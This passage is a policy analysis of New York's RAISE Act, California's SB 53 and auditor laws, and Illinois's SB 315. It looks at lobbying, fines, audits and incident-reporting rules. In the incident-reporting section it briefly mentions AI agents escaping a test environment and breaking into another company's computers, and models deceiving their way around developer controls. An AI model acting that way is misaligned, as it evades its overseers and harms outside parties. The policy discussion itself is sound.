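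A modest law can also make a stronger one harder to pass. A governor can point to the existing law when someone asks for more, and companies can argue that a second set of rules would add cost without adding safety. Other states may copy the first law because its text has already been through lobbying and been signed by a governor. If Congress then sets a national standard and bars states from exceeding it, only Congress can strengthen that standard.

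Jessica Ji, the Georgetown analyst, told Tech Brew that she did not expect SB 53 to change much because many of the biggest companies already published the information it calls for. If she is right, the law will produce little evidence for the next one, which is a further difficulty for Woodside's hope.

New York's RAISE Act is the best test so far. The legislature passed it in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul decided on it afterward, when she could use California's law as a model.

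### How New York's bill became a near copy of California's

Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. Alex Bores's unpublished January draft had required third-party audits, but the version they passed, *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), did not. It was still much stronger than SB 53. It barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to put safeguards in place against that risk and keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could seek court orders as well as fines. The bill also covered smaller models that a company trained on a frontier model's output (knowledge distillation), if the computing for them cost more than $5 million.

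The governor had a lot of control over what happened next. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that New York legislators customarily wait for the governor to request a bill before sending it to her, and she can wait until the end of the year to request a controversial one. She can then offer to sign it if the legislature agrees to pass specified changes, known as a chapter amendment, in the new year. The RAISE Act reached Hochul only in December, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025).

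Hochul's opening offer was to replace the bill's whole text with SB 53's. Lapowsky's report for Transformer, *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, relied on two anonymous people who had read her edits, one of whom described the message as "Take it or leave it." Negotiations stalled at first, but legislative leaders won back several points, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. The agreed amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeal the original article and replace it. Hochul signed these final terms on 27 March 2026.

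| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Release of dangerous models | Ban where a model would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
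| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| What developers must report | Critical harm, or events such as a theft of model weights that show an increased risk of it | Mostly events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophe | Same as SB 53 |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
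| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Hochul complained in her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a reasonable objection to a ban on "unreasonable risk", and critics had said the same about SB 1047. It doesn't explain why she cut the fines by nine tenths, since $10 million is as specific as $1 million. The new maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue. The fines apply only to large developers, so a start-up with little revenue that trained a frontier model would have to report an incident but would face no fine under the act for failing to do so.

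The change to incident reports matters most for Woodside's argument, because reports are a main source of the evidence he hoped for. Suppose a model escapes a test environment and breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. The June 2025 text covered a model acting without a user's request if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended text, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer might still have to report the event under a separate category, but only if the model used deception to get around the developer's controls in a way that showed materially higher catastrophic risk.

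### Whether SB 53 became a ceiling

One of Lapowsky's sources said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that Hochul's proposal would make it "suddenly become the ceiling". The same article reports the view that signing her version differed little from vetoing the bill. The large developers already had to obey these rules in California, so New York would mainly be letting a second attorney general punish them.

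That complaint was about the opening offer, and the final law includes more. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, which starts when a company has reason to believe an incident has occurred. Safety plans must also describe "in detail" how a company handles risks, while California requires only a description of its approach. Bores said the result "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, called the law the strongest in the country.

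Gounardes's boast was defensible, though the two laws differed little. The most promising difference is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which the state's large AI developers will fund. The office can write rules that require more reporting or publication than the statute does, a power no California body has. From 2028 it must also report every year on incidents and recommend changes to the act. But its power to add requirements concerns information, so the office could hardly use that power to ban a release.

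Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he was happy with the outcome but "not satisfied that this is the end of the conversation", and he promised to try again for the provisions he had lost. He and Bores had another option, because the stronger original would have taken effect if the legislature had failed to pass the amendments in time. Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, said that legislators would not be doing their jobs if they let that happen. Breaking the agreement would presumably have made Hochul much less willing to sign their next bill.

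Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) made the best case for copying another state's law in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary. People who wanted Congress to override state laws had predicted many conflicting state rules. Phillips-Robins and Singer argued that two large states now had nearly identical rules for frontier developers, which was evidence against that prediction, at least on this subject, and weakened the case for preemption. They also noted that a leaked draft of Trump's December executive order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not. Tech:NYC, a technology industry group, also welcomed the signed act for its coordination with California.

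One weakness in the argument is that Utah's bill closely resembled SB 53, yet the White House killed it in the same month. Phillips-Robins and Singer also doubted that the copied rules would do much unless the states learned to use them, because neither law says how officials should analyse the reports they receive.

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act compared the two bills and said that California and New York could create "a new, de facto national standard", according to the New York State Senate's *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* (2025). They were urging Hochul to sign the RAISE Act as it stood. But once California's terms were law, a governor who wanted one standard could most easily get it by adopting those terms.

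Whether SB 53 held New York back depends on what Hochul would have done without it. She might have signed something closer to the June text, in which case New York lost a ban on dangerous releases because of California's compromise. Or she might have vetoed the bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, because no other governor had yet signed anything like it. We can't tell which from the record, but SB 53 did give her a ready replacement for every provision that the industry disliked.

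### The lobbying of Hochul

The industry campaigned hard against the RAISE Act. According to Lapowsky, the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in New York during 2025. The Public Press reports that in the weeks before Hochul's deadline, the group spent over $100,000 on online advertisements alone and sent New Yorkers a barrage of text messages. Gounardes joked that the messages said his bill would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". Leading the Future released an attack on Bores in the week that Hochul's proposal became public. One of Lapowsky's sources said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her."

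Hochul was also raising money for her re-election. The Public Press, citing The New York Times, reports that she sought donations in San Francisco with help from Julie Samuels, head of Tech:NYC, and Ron Conway, the investor whom Scott Alexander had suspected of influencing Newsom's veto. But in October, while his bill awaited her decision, Bores had co-hosted a fundraiser for her that brought in nearly $250,000. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said campaign donations have no effect on the governor's decisions.

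A gut reaction isn't much evidence, and Hochul received money from both sides. She doesn't seem to have simply followed the local industry's wishes. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and her proposal left that wording out too. She seems to have wanted California's text as such. She may have feared the industry, and Phillips-Robins and Singer thought it likely that SB 53 looked less vulnerable to a backlash. She may also have been responding to Washington, since Trump had said that same week that he would sign an order establishing "One Rulebook" for AI. Either motive would have led her to the same choice, so we can't tell from it which was stronger.

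### Illinois adds an audit

SB 53 did not become a ceiling for later state laws. Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It adopts the $500 million revenue test and New York's deadlines and fines, and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit a significant new obligation with no counterpart in California or New York. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later.

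The Illinois law thus requires the yearly audit that was lost with SB 1047, though it starts two years later than it would have under that bill. People who had worked on the earlier bills helped shape it. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) names Scott Wisor of Secure AI, SB 53's co-sponsor, as one of the advocates involved. Anthropic also supported the bill. Dougherty mentions none of SB 1047's three original sponsors, so the connection to the earlier bills is mainly through Secure AI, which joined the campaign for SB 53.

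OpenAI supported SB 315 too, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who works on global affairs at OpenAI, told an Illinois Senate committee that states could help create "a de facto national direction of travel" if they aligned their frameworks. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

Both sides of the argument can cite OpenAI's change of mind. An advocate of first steps would say that California's law got the company used to regulation, so a stricter law no longer alarmed it. A sceptic would say that OpenAI wanted states to copy one another and accepted an undemanding audit in exchange. The audit is fairly undemanding because it checks only whether a company follows its own published plan. Wisor said that a company could follow its plan fully and pass the audit while its model remained too risky to release. He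 wanted outside evaluators to judge the risks themselves.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends the modest version, arguing that experts still disagree about how to measure safety. It also points out that some companies' plans contain phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can check. Such an audit can even reward vagueness, since a company that promises less has fewer ways to fail. The article says that New York first passed a similar audit duty and later removed it, but the text the legislature passed in June 2025 contained no such duty.

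NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois bill, SB 315, and TechNet objected that private auditors would make subjective judgments without national standards. The two biggest developers disagreed with their trade groups about the bill, so it is hard to call it simply what industry wanted.

SB 53 probably did not supply the evidence for the Illinois bill either. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, argued for it by citing an AI-inspired mass shooting, an attack on a municipal water utility, and Mythos, which Anthropic had itself announced. SB 53 did give Illinois legislators a text to extend and a set of duties that the companies were already performing.

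### California registers auditors but requires no audits

California's own next step was smaller. The legislature removed the audits from SB 53 in 2025, and *SB 813* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that the state still did not require independent audits of AI. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on the subject.

AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register with the state, avoid conflicts of interest and keep records for ten years. SB 813 creates a higher, optional grade of auditor, approved by the state for expertise in assessing AI risks. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Hiring one may help a company in court, because SB 813 makes an audit "relevant to, but not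 conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model. The exact effect of this provision is unclear, but it may reduce what a careful company has to pay.

Fathom, an AI policy organisation, sponsored SB 813, and several AI safety groups supported it. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said on the California Senate website that it carried out a main recommendation of Newsom's expert panel. AB 1405 came from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that had proposed adding audits to both SB 1047 and SB 53. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," she said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. So the people who had wanted audits before were still pursuing them, and they accepted a version that makes audits voluntary.

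Tech trade associations opposed SB 813, and the Business Software Alliance opposed both bills, warning that California would create its own system while national and international standards were still developing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both. An optional audit with a possible legal advantage is close to ideal for a developer. The laws also help advocates, because they begin to answer an objection critics had raised since SB 1047, that there were no qualified auditors and no agreed way to audit. If a later legislature wants to require audits, it will have registered auditors to assign.

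Nine days later Newsom went further by executive order. He moved up several of the new laws' deadlines by about a year and asked for expert advice on four stronger measures: independent evaluators inside frontier companies, outside verification of the companies' safety plans, a government-checked "kill switch", and broader incident reports that include loss of control. With the kill switch, he was asking whether a version of the shutdown duty in SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, was feasible.

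The order gives some support to the idea that one law leads to another, since it builds on SB 53 and would fix a gap in that law's incident reports. But it only requested recommendations, and the attack on Hugging Face about two months earlier probably did more to prompt it than anything a company had filed under SB 53.

### New York's second attempt

Gounardes had said he would come back, and in November 2026 New York lawmakers proposed a second RAISE Act. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost $90 million, three times the maximum Hochul had refused. The bill would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, bringing back a spending test at ten times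 the old level. It would require yearly outside audits, quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out, and a senior officer's signature on filings. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the state would license the auditors, and regulators might be able to limit the computing power that companies use, a limit SB 1047 did not include.

Hochul also said in September that the state could require a kill switch, according to Spangler's (2026) *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. In November she launched a state-run AI testing programme at Binghamton University, saying that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word". More than 80 New York scientists will contribute to it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that the programme will help the new office review companies'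 safety plans, which partly answers Phillips-Robins and Singer's doubt about whether anyone would know what to do with them. The programme can study only what the companies make public, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out, so it has no access to unreleased models.

The second RAISE Act is still a proposal. If it passes, New York's custom would let Governor Hochul hold it until the end of 2027 and renegotiate its terms. The first act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so legislators will take up the stronger bill with almost no incident reports from the weaker law to guide them.
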